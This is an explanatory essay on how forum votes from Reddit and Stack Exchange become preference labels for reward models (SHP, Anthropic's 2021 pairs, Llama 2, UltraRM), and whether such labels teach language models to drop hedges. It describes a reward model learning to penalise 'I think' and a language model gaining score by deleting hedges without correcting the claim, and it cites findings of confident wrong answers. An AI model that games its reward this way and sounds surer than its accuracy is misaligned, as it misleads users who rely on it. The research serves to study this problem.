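# What Reddit vote data teaches reward models about expressing confidence

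## Reward models, preference pairs and calibrated confidence

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a piece of text a numerical score. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores in training to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each of which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks one of them as preferred.

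Developers usually get the label by paying someone to read both responses and choose one. Internet forums are a cheaper source. Reddit is divided into topic forums called subreddits, where members vote comments up or down. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public dataset, uses those votes to label about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits.

Readers may vote partly on tone. If comments that sound sure of themselves collect more votes, a reward model trained on those votes could learn to score confident wording higher, and a language model trained with that reward model could then sound surer than it should. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and researchers have tested some of them mostly on paid raters' labels, which are a different kind of data from votes.

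### How a reward model learns from pairs

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a three-step process. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is usually built from a language model too, by adding a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole text into a single score, r.

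Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score, p = e^r, and dividing top and bottom by p(A), gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

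The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded labels probable, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the label marks A as preferred and 1.31 if it marks B. Training pushes the scores together after a label for B much harder than it pushes them apart after a label for A. Over many comparisons of A and B, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labels that favor A, so a gap of 1 is right if A wins about 73 times in 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory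 of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a score from this type of reward model is not the probability that the response is correct. The loss does not take into account whether a response is true. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may also reward confidence in a wrong answer. The loss treats a label given for tone the same as one given for content.

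Besides supplying the reward in training, a reward model can pick among finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose two candidates differ only in the words "I think", and those words lower the score by 0.1. The predicted chance that a rater would prefer the version without them is only about 0.52, but the system will choose that version every time.

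### One answer in three wordings

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, illustrate the wordings at issue with a question about the capital of Mauritania:

- Plain statement: "It's Nouakchott."
- Strengthener: "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott."
- Hedge: "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."

The hedged, strengthened and plain versions all give the same answer. A hedge, which linguists also call a weakener, lowers the writer's commitment to that answer. A strengthener raises that commitment, and the plain version contains neither.

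Linguists divide these groups further, and *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) lists the main types. Approximators such as "about" or "somewhat" make the content of a claim less precise. Plausibility shields such as "I think" are more relevant here because they lower the speaker's commitment without changing the content. Strengtheners include boosters such as "undoubtedly" and factive verbs such as "know" ("I know it's Nouakchott"), which presuppose that the answer is true. The paper also reports that on question-and-answer websites in a popular collection of training text, markers of certainty tended to appear in questions and markers of uncertainty in answers, so hedging is normal when people answer strangers online.

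People sometimes hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that found people hedge out of politeness, towards someone of higher status, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Hedging words are also imprecise. In the studies the paper cites, speakers and listeners took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

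### Two kinds of calibration

Expressed confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the claims made with that confidence are true. If a forum writer adds "I'm about 70% sure" to each of ten claims and seven are true, the writer's confidence is calibrated. If only four are true, the writer is overconfident, and if all ten are true, the writer is underconfident. Ten claims are too few to judge a real writer, since luck could easily turn seven into five or nine. If the writer with seven true claims deletes the phrase everywhere, accuracy stays at seven in ten, but readers see ten claims that sound settled, three of which are false.

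A reward model's own predictions about preferences can also be well or poorly calibrated. Among all the pairs where a well-calibrated model gives one response a 73% chance of winning, that response should win 73% of the time. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model scores four candidate responses to each prompt. They turned the scores into probabilities, grouped similar predictions, and compared each group's average with the observed success rate. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate. The link was strong but imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise formatting or wording constraints.

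A reward model can be well calibrated to raters' preferences and still favour overconfident text. Suppose raters choose the plain version over the hedged version in 60 of 100 pairs whose content is otherwise identical. A reward model that gives the plain version a 0.6 probability of being preferred in each pair is perfectly calibrated to those choices. But it also scores the hedged version lower in every pair, even when the hedge matches what the writer knows. Improving this calibration makes the model match the raters more closely, including their biases.

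### What readers make of a missing hedge

In late 2023 Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to the three wordings. They recruited 25 participants in the United States and showed each one 106 trivia questions about national capitals, chosen so that few people would know the answers. An imaginary AI agent called Marvin replied to each question. Participants saw only the opening words of the reply, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

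Participants relied on strengthened replies 89.4% of the time and on plain ones 86.3% of the time. They relied on hedged replies only 9.5% of the time, and otherwise chose to look the answer up. A plain statement was enough to convey confidence, and adding "I'm certain" raised reliance by only 3.1 percentage points.

Phrases that declare doubt outright greatly lower the hedged average. Participants relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". The milder phrases are more relevant to forum comments, where a commenter may open with "I think" and then explain the answer at length. The sample was also small and entirely American, and the task measured reliance on an AI agent. Participants didn't vote or compare two answers, and a reader who looks up a hedged answer instead of relying on it may well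 still be grateful for the warning.

In a follow-up, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. They found a similar ranking of reply types to the 2024 study, but lower reliance. In English, participants relied on strengthened replies about 66% of the time, well below the 2024 level, and on plain replies even more often. In Japanese, where hedging is more common in everyday speech, the same people relied on hedged replies more readily than in English. How much a hedge reduces reliance therefore depends partly on the language and how common hedging is in it.

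Zhou and colleagues also tested whether hedges help people make good decisions. Three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each, saw Marvin's full answers, and learned after every round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. In the first group, Marvin used confident wording only in correct answers and hedges only in wrong ones, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

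For the second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers within the first 20 rounds. Participants averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, although by then Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again. For the third group, Marvin hedged on five correct answers instead, and participants averaged 66% early on, then 98%. Well-placed hedges helped these participants, and a few overconfident errors lowered later scores more than a few unnecessary hedges did.

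### The argument in five premises

Approval, accuracy and expressed confidence are easy to confuse. Votes and raters' choices record approval. Accuracy is whether the claims are true, and expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds. If someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, "I think it's Nouakchott" is accurate and hedged, while "It's definitely Nouadhibou" is wrong and confident. Either comment could finish at the top of the thread, perhaps because it came first or included a good joke.

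Asking people to judge accuracy does not fully separate it from tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking et al. (2023) had language models write outputs of varying assertiveness and found that the tone skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factuality. Their evidence comes from annotators, not forum voters, but it is a good reason to check accuracy against an answer key instead of relying on readers' impressions.

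With those distinctions in place, the worry about vote data becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Forum votes become preference labels, with the higher-scoring comment in each pair marked as preferred.
2. Approval, as votes record it, is a poor guide to accuracy.
3. Voters mark down hedged comments, over and above any difference in content.
4. A reward model trained on these labels learns the penalty and applies it to new text.
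5. A language model trained with that reward model then hedges too little.

The second and third premises have to be considered together. People who hedge may be wrong more often. If so, they lose some votes for inaccuracy, and the penalty is partly deserved. Even a deserved penalty can do harm if a reward model learns to apply it to the wording, because a language model can then raise its score by deleting "I think" without correcting the claim that follows. The fourth premise could fail because the pattern may be too faint, or too correlated with features such as length, for a reward model to learn.

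Recent evidence shows the outcome described in the last premise, but not its cause. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But wording scored only 0.56 at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

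The 75.3% figure is probably a little high by the definitions used here, because the coding scheme put answers containing "likely" in the same middle category as plain statements. The researchers measured only the models' behaviour, which votes, paid raters' choices or pretraining text could each have produced.

The third premise is often summarized as "assertive wins", which covers two different claims. One is that strengtheners are rewarded, so "It's definitely Nouakchott" beats "It's Nouakchott". The other is that hedges are penalized, so "It's Nouakchott" beats "I think it's Nouakchott". Both could be true, but they lead to different language models. Rewarding strengtheners would fill responses with "definitely" and "without a doubt", while penalizing hedges would produce plain statements, which readers take as confident anyway.

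Current models look more like the product of a penalty for hedging than of a reward for assertive wording. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected used assertive wording. Zhou and colleagues also found a penalty for hedges when they probed a reward model and preference datasets whose labels did not come from forum votes. A test that compares a strengthened answer only with a hedged one cannot distinguish the penalty from the reward, because the strengthened answer should win in either case, so the test has to compare each wording with the plain statement.

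## How forum votes become preference labels

Reddit readers upvote, downvote or scroll past each comment individually, often without looking at the rest of the thread. A dataset builder later pairs two comments and treats the higher score as if voters had chosen between the two. The builder has to decide which comments can be paired and when a higher score counts as a preference, and both decisions affect what a reward model can learn about confident wording.

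### How SHP builds a pair

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues first chose 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers each, according to the documentation for Stanford's SHP dataset. They wanted subreddits where people ask questions, value answers for being helpful, and rely on more than personal experience.

The 385,563 pairs are spread unevenly across forums. The engineering, cooking and baking forums supply about 42% of them. The history forum askhistorians, where moderators expect citations, supplies less than 1%. The forum asksciencefiction, which takes questions about fictional worlds, supplies more pairs than askdocs, askphysics and askscience combined.

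The team then collected up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so they took those and searched for similar ones. They kept text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10 and dropped any that were edited, marked as adult content, or written by moderators or deleted users.

The dataset draws on up to 50 top-level comments from each post, meaning direct replies to the question. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one, and both comments in a pair need a score of at least 2. The dataset excludes comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. It also excludes replies to other comments, so a correction posted as a reply to a confident answer is missing.

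Finally, a higher score counts as a preference only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted first, because older comments have had longer to collect votes.

Suppose someone in askbaking asks why a loaf collapsed. At 12:10 Ana blames the yeast, and at 13:10 Ben blames the oven temperature. Ana's comment gets 40 points and Ben's gets 90. Ben's comment scored higher despite being posted an hour later, so the pair enters the dataset with his comment labeled as preferred. The score ratio is 90/40, or 2.25, and the time difference is 3,600 seconds.

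If Ben had instead posted an hour before Ana, and the scores were still 90 for him and 40 for her, his 50-point lead could come from a better answer or from the extra hour of voting. The final scores can't show which, so the team would discard the pair.

The card describes this rule in two opposite ways. In its introduction, comment A counts as preferred if it was written after comment B and still scored higher. The list of selection criteria instead requires that "A was written no later than B", which would keep the pairs that the introduction rules out.

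The data's seconds_difference field shows that the introduction is right. The card defines this field as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other one, and says it is never negative. A record with full timestamps in the documentation of *SHP-2*, a larger successor, confirms this. The preferred comment appeared two seconds after the other and scored 340 points to the other's 166. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which used SHP, describes the rule the same way.

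That record also shows a hedged comment winning. The question was how to take raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds. The preferred comment begins "Pectinex, perhaps?", and the commenter wonders whether this enzyme would free the seeds. The other commenter states flatly that raspberry stains fade, which doesn't answer the question. One record can't show how voters treat hedges in general. This one illustrates why that is hard to learn from SHP, since the two comments differ in content as well as wording, and here the content probably mattered more.

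### What the selection rules leave out

The rules have side effects that are easier to see in a whole thread. Here is an invented one with four comments:

| Comment | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00 | 60 |
| B | 12:30 | 25 |
| C | 13:00 | 80 |
| D | 14:00 | −3 |

Four comments make six possible pairs. Comment D falls below the minimum score, which removes three of them. The pair of A and B fails the time rule because A scored higher but was posted first. C is the preferred comment in both remaining pairs, so A appears in the dataset only as a rejected comment, despite its 60 points.

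In SHP, the first comment in a thread can never be the preferred one in a pair, and the last can never be the losing one, unless another comment appeared in the same second. Any systematic difference between early and late comments will therefore show up in the labels. For example, late commenters may write with more assurance because they have read the other answers, or they may hedge more because someone has already given the obvious answer. Either habit would link hedging to the labels even if voters didn't care about hedging.

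Every comment starts with a score of 1, so the minimum score of 2 requires at least one more upvote than downvotes. A comment with ten of each has a score of 1 and is excluded, just like a comment that nobody voted on. Answers that the community rejected are also excluded, so "dispreferred" in SHP means less popular than another answer that people also liked, not wrong. The label also doesn't record the margin. A win by 3 points to 2 gets the same label as a win by 340 to 166, although users of the dataset can filter pairs by score ratio.

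SHP leaves out comments that scored below 2, which could affect what a reward model learns about confidence. If voters pushed some hedged answers below that score, SHP omits the strongest penalties for hedging. It also omits the confident, wrong answers that readers voted down to −20, so a reward model trained on SHP is never trained on comparisons in which those answers lose.

### Anthropic's recipe from 2021

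Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an earlier method for turning votes into labels in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues wanted reward models, which they call preference models, to learn more from small sets of human choices, so they first trained the models on large public datasets. They used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million from Reddit. They also used 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, but those relied on editors' decisions to undo suspected vandalism, not on votes.

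On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. The researchers combined this mark with the votes:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

The researchers gave a score of −1 to any answer with a negative vote total. For each question, they sampled two answers with different scores, and they skipped the question if no such pair existed.

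Because the score is logarithmic, each further point takes roughly twice as many votes. An accepted answer with 15 upvotes scores log₂(16) + 1 = 5. An unaccepted answer with 30 upvotes scores log₂(31), or about 4.95, which rounds to 5. The two answers tie and can't form a pair, although the second has twice as many votes. The unaccepted answer would need at least 45 upvotes to win and would lose with 21 or fewer.

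Acceptance is therefore worth about as much as doubling the votes, and it depends on one person. This is a reason for caution, because that person asked without knowing the answer. But someone with a broken program can try the suggested fix before accepting it, which most voters probably don't do, so acceptance may be based on a test of the answer.

The recipe's rounding also removes many near-ties that SHP would keep, and, unlike in SHP, an answer with a negative vote total can be the worse answer in a pair.

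For Reddit, Askell and colleagues sampled pairs of comment sequences that differed only in the final comment, and labelled the sequence whose final comment had more upvotes as better. They removed bots and deleted comments and used a list of subreddits they considered high quality, from askscience to Showerthoughts. But their description includes no rule about posting time, so the pair that Stanford would discard, in which Ben posted first and leads by 90 votes to 40, could enter this dataset with Ben's comment labelled as better.

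The researchers then turned every ranked pair into two new pairs by putting a marker in front of each text. If A beat B, the model had to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". Each new pair contains the same text twice, so the model learns to sort texts into good and bad instead of placing them on a long scale. In later training on other data, the model trained this way did better than the one trained on rankings, by about 5% on average with 500 pairs and by about 2% with 5,000. The researchers suspected that a model trained on rankings often has to unlearn them when the new data ranks text differently.

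If they are right, a hedge penalty learned from votes might also fade in later training, provided the later labels don't favour the same wording. The researchers also hypothesised that training on comparisons alone tends to teach trivial features, such as length and how often certain words occur. Results improved when they added training to imitate the better text in each pair. "I think" and "probably" are common, short and easy to detect, so they could well be features of this kind, though the experiments didn't test hedges.

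The same paper says that an honest assistant should be calibrated, but neither upvotes nor acceptance measures calibration. Someone who writes "I'm 80% sure" gets the same credit for an upvote regardless of how often they have been right about similar claims.

### Votes on Reddit and ratings of Reddit text

Other datasets draw on Reddit, but their labels don't always come from votes. Facebook's AI researchers built ELI5 from about 270,000 questions on explainlikeimfive, askscience and AskHistorians. It includes answers and their scores but no preference labels. Turning those scores directly into pairs would favour early comments, which is why Stanford added the time rule.

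SHP-2 extends Stanford's approach to 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. It allows Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, on the reasoning that a negative score there probably marks misinformation rather than abuse and is therefore a useful signal.

Other datasets use text from Reddit but take their preference labels from raters instead of votes. For the TL;DR comparisons, OpenAI paid people to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. *WebGPT* (2021), also from OpenAI, took most of its questions from ELI5, and raters compared answers written with the help of web pages. Its released dataset has 19,578 comparisons, each with a strength of preference between −1 and 1.

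| Dataset | Text | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit comments | Votes |
| SHP-2 | Reddit comments and Stack Exchange answers | Votes |
| Anthropic's Reddit pairs | Reddit comments | Votes |
| Anthropic's Stack Exchange pairs | Stack Exchange answers | Votes and the questioner's acceptance |
| ELI5 | Reddit questions and answers | No preference label, only scores |
| TL;DR comparisons | Summaries of Reddit posts | Paid raters |
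| WebGPT comparisons | Answers to questions, mostly from ELI5 | Paid raters |

A paid rater has to choose, usually with instructions about what to look for, while a voter can ignore a comment and is guided only by the forum's customs. Paid raters might therefore mark down a hedge that voters would forgive, or the other way round.

Research papers often don't distinguish forum votes from annotators' judgments. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) gives the feedback type as "human" for both Stack Overflow upvotes and the TL;DR comparisons. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) describes SHP as human-annotated. This is true in that humans cast the votes, but readers could easily take it to mean that annotators chose between two comments, which nobody did.

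### What moves a vote besides quality

Votes depend on what people see. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) used a browser extension to record the Reddit activity of 309 volunteers for a year, and found that they were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

A small early advantage can therefore grow. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) found an example on Hacker News, a site where people share and vote on technology links. The study compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Some started on the first page and others on the second or third, largely because of what else was in the ranking at the time. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4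 for the third.

Readers also react to the score itself, an effect known as herding. It is hard to detect in ordinary data because a comment with a high score may simply be good. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that separating herding from quality takes a randomized experiment. Taylor ran one with Lev Muchnik and Sinan Aral on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit.

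The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the researchers gave 4,049 of them an automatic upvote on posting and 1,942 an automatic downvote, and left the other 95,290 alone. Users then cast 308,515 votes on these comments.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports that the artificial upvote made a positive vote 32% more likely. This increase is relative, so if 5% of viewers would otherwise have upvoted a comment, about 6.6% would do so after the artificial vote. Final ratings rose by 25% on average. The artificial downvote had no lasting effect on average, because users who corrected it offset those who followed it. According to MIT News, herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". SHP's subreddits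 cover mostly different subjects, so the 25% figure may not apply to them.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a different pattern from an experiment on Reddit itself, which involved casting random votes on new comments and checking their scores four days later. Across 96,486 comments, one upvote didn't significantly raise the average score, while one downvote lowered it by 37.4%. Most comments got no votes at all, so the average depends heavily on a few popular ones. Some other tests in the paper did detect an effect of upvotes on the overall distribution of scores.

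The two sites display comments differently, which may explain the disagreement. The site in the earlier experiment put recent comments first, whereas Reddit ranks them by votes and by default shows only the top 200. In a long Reddit thread, one early downvote may hide a comment, so that few people see it and can offset the downvote. If some early readers downvote an answer because it sounds unsure, the ranking could turn their mild dislike into a large difference in score. The same could happen if they downvote it for any other reason.

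In one study, 309 volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had not first opened the content or the comments. A post's content is often a click away, but a comment's text usually appears on the page, so people who vote on comments have at least had the chance to read them. They may still skim the opening words or skip the sources that a comment links to. The study doesn't show how often that happens, and its volunteers may not be typical voters, since they were willing to install tracking software.

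Active users also have more influence than quiet ones. About half of the volunteers voted in less than 1% of their recorded interactions. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the overall vote on a Reddit post predicts the votes of particular members. It was right 65.9% of the time, compared with about 82% for a model that used who had voted and the post's content. A score can therefore hide a good deal of disagreement, and some of those who disagree may be people who appreciate a careful "probably" in an answer.

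Stanford's time rule removes only one of these influences, the head start, by ensuring that the preferred comment has never been on the page longer than the other. More people may still have seen the preferred comment, since a late comment that collects a few quick upvotes can climb above an older one before most readers arrive. Herding, skimming and the dominance of active voters all remain. The card acknowledges herding and warns that independent votes might have produced different labels.

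### What equal exposure would change

Stoddard tried to estimate how scores would look without most of these distortions. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the same number of people saw every article and nobody could see the current scores. He recorded votes on Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014 and fitted this model to them:

expected votes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log(current score))

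The position term accounts for how many people look at that place in the list, and the quality term is specific to the article. The other two terms account for articles going stale and for herding. Because the exponential turns sums into products, each term multiplies the expected number of votes. Moving an article to a place that twice as many people look at should double its votes and leave its quality unchanged.

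Stoddard tested the method on an earlier experiment in which people downloaded songs from a website. Some visitors saw the songs ranked by popularity, while others saw them in random order without download counts. Using only data from the ranked lists, the model predicted the songs' relative popularity in the random list well.

Estimated quality and actual score were fairly closely correlated on the news sites. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the five subreddits. Articles of similar quality could still receive very different scores, but mediocre ones rarely reached the very top.

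This is moderately good news for vote-derived pairs, since it suggests that scores reflect more than luck and timing. But the study covered links to outside articles, not answers to questions. It also left out articles that disappeared too quickly to analyse, which are the most likely to have suffered from bad luck.

Stoddard's quality is still a measure of popularity. It estimates how many votes an article would get under fairer conditions, whatever people's reasons for voting. If readers prefer answers that sound certain, then sounding certain raises an answer's quality by this definition. Equal exposure and better timing rules wouldn't remove the resulting penalty for hedging from the labels. Equal exposure might even make the preference easier for a reward model to learn, because the labels would contain less noise.

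### Where developers have used vote-derived pairs

The best-known use of vote-derived preference pairs is in Llama 2, the language model that Meta released in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 2.9 million comparisons in its reward-model data, including 1,038,480 from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP. Together these two sources make up 38% of the total, and about three quarters of the comparisons that Meta didn't collect itself.

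Forum votes probably had a smaller share in the actual training. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness data, plus an equal amount sampled from its safety data and the open datasets. It first used the open datasets while its own annotators were still working, and kept them because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. So votes contributed to Llama 2's reward models, but any overconfidence in Llama 2's answers could equally come from the paid annotators or from earlier training.

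SHP had a clearer role in UltraRM, an openly available reward model. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a training mix of 749,702 pairs, of which 198,556, or 26%, came from SHP. The largest part, 340,025 pairs, used GPT-4 ratings, and the rest came from human comparisons of summaries and chatbot replies. If UltraRM penalizes hedges, we can't tell from the training mix alone which source caused this.

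Researchers were still using SHP and UltraRM in 2026. Ashrafi and colleagues used SHP and a set of chatbot conversations to test a way to steer a language model while it writes. They used UltraRM both to train the steering component and as one measure of success. The SHP experiments therefore relied on vote data twice, in the dataset and in the reward model.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used SHP pairs from askacademia, askbaking, askengineers and askphilosophy to train language models. The researchers judged the results on these subreddits with SteamSHP, a reward model that Stanford trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data. A bias that SteamSHP had learned from SHP would therefore be hard to notice. If both models had learned from the votes to favor plain statements over hedged ones, the language model would drop its hedges and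 SteamSHP would score that as an improvement.

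## Whether community approval tracks accuracy

A group can be right more often than any of its members, which is the best reason to expect votes to track accuracy. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem to this effect in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of it. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters all have the same chance of being right, above one half, and are right or wrong independently of each other, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (for odd sizes, which rule out ties) and approaches 100%.

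Take the collapsed loaf from the previous section, which Ana blamed on the yeast and Ben on the oven temperature. Suppose one of them is right, and eleven bakers each pick the right explanation 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.753

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bakers are right. A majority of the eleven bakers is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. But if each baker is right only 40% of the time, adding bakers makes the majority less accurate. A majority of eleven is then right in 24.7% of cases, and a majority of 101 in about 2%.

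### Copied votes and shared mistakes

The herding experiments described earlier suggest that some voters follow the votes they can see. The table shows how this affects the eleven bakers' vote, depending on how often the last ten copy the first.

| Behaviour of the last ten voters | Majority right, if each judges correctly 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judges correctly 40% of the time |
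|---|---|---|
| Never copy | 75% | 25% |
| Each copies the first voter half the time | 62% | 38% |
| Always copy | 60% | 40% |

When everyone copies, eleven votes reflect one person's opinion. Copying half the time is nearly as bad, because the first voter's mistake then leads most of the others to make it too. In the weak crowd, copying helps a little because it keeps errors from accumulating.

Voters can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in the sense the theorem requires, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. For example, bakers who learned from the same cookbook may all upvote its errors.

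Suppose that four questions in five are ordinary, and each baker is right on these 70% of the time, while the fifth involves a popular kitchen myth, on which each is right only 20% of the time. The average is still 60%. A majority of eleven bakers is now right about 74% of the time, hardly worse than before. But a majority of a million bakers would be right on every ordinary question and wrong on every myth, so accuracy would level off at 80%. For this sort of reason, the encyclopedia entry defends the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable but rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible.

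Reddit departs from the theorem more fundamentally because nobody asks its voters which comment is true. They can upvote both comments, neither, or the funnier one. The theorem's result therefore depends on how often a vote favours the accurate answer, which may be much less often than the voter knows the answer. If experts voted only for what made them laugh, their votes would identify the accurate answer no better than chance.

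Large vote counts can also contain less information than they seem to. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which people saw pairs of images from a subreddit and chose the one they liked better. Most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes, but knowing which one had the higher score was about as useful for predicting people's choices as asking 2.4 other people. The equivalent rose to about 11 people under a cruder way of pooling answers, which is overconfident when there are only a few of them. The experiment concerned taste, so it can't show whether votes track facts, but it does show that a thousand votes may predict people's choices less well than a dozen direct comparisons.

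Since 2013, Reddit moderators have been able to hide a comment's score for up to a day after it appears, which should make votes more independent. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 68 matched software and data science communities that either showed or hid their scores. Communities that hid scores had more contributions, both good and bad, but fewer that took much effort, such as comments containing code. The researchers found little or no evidence for their prediction that hiding scores would draw attention away from early comments. They didn't check whether the highest-voted comments became more accurate.

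### True and false news on Reddit

The largest study to compare Reddit scores with an outside standard of truth concerns political news. In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett (2023) searched all Reddit posts and comments from 2016 to 2018 for posts that linked to another website and had a reply linking to PolitiFact, Snopes or the Washington Post Fact Checker. They used the fact-checker's verdict as the standard of truth for 10,785 discussion threads.

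Posts with a "true" verdict had a mean score of 3,510, about twice the 1,770 for posts with a "false" verdict. They also averaged more comments, 930 compared with 582. Earlier research on Twitter had found the reverse, with false stories spreading further and faster than true ones.

The fact-checks themselves may explain the gap, so it doesn't necessarily show that Reddit's voters recognise false news. Bond and Garrett also examined 18,073 threads that linked to the same stories but had no reply citing a fact-checker. In those threads, false stories drew more comments than true ones (87 against 61), but the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps readers lost interest in false stories once someone had exposed them. In threads with a fact-check, the rate of commenting on false stories fell faster after the fact-check appeared. Or perhaps popular posts were more likely to attract a fact-check,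 especially if they were true. Reddit doesn't make the timing of votes easily available, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the votes or the fact-checks came first.

The scores of the fact-checking comments are closer to what a preference dataset contains. Comments linking to a fact-check that confirmed a claim averaged 41.5 points, while those linking to one that refuted a claim averaged 26.6. Both kinds passed on a professional fact-checker's verdict, so a difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap. True stories had busier threads, which may have brought more voters to the comments. Readers may also prefer to hear that a story they liked is true.

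There are several reasons not to extend the results on news posts to answers. Two political subreddits, r/politics and r/The_Donald, supplied about a quarter of the posts, and people there may vote for whatever suits their side. The sample contains only claims that were plausible enough for someone to check and uncertain enough to need checking. Bond and Garrett also compared posts in different threads, whereas a preference pair consists of two answers to one question. Finally, all the high-scoring true stories had a fact-check beneath them, but a question about baking, for example, rarely gets one.

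### Expert grades for top-voted medical advice

For *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 300 posts from two skincare subreddits, each with a photograph and a question about what was wrong. For each post, they took the highest-voted comment that offered a diagnosis. Three board-certified dermatologists then made their own diagnoses and graded the comment.

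The comments averaged 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.33 out of 5 for being misleading or dangerous, where higher is worse. In 31% of cases, the comment's diagnosis matched none of the three dermatologists' diagnoses. The other 69% weren't necessarily right, because the dermatologists all agreed in only 52.3% of cases, so a comment could match one of them and contradict the other two. They had also seen the comment before making their diagnoses, which may have biased them towards it. Blurry photographs and thin medical histories made the task hard for everyone.

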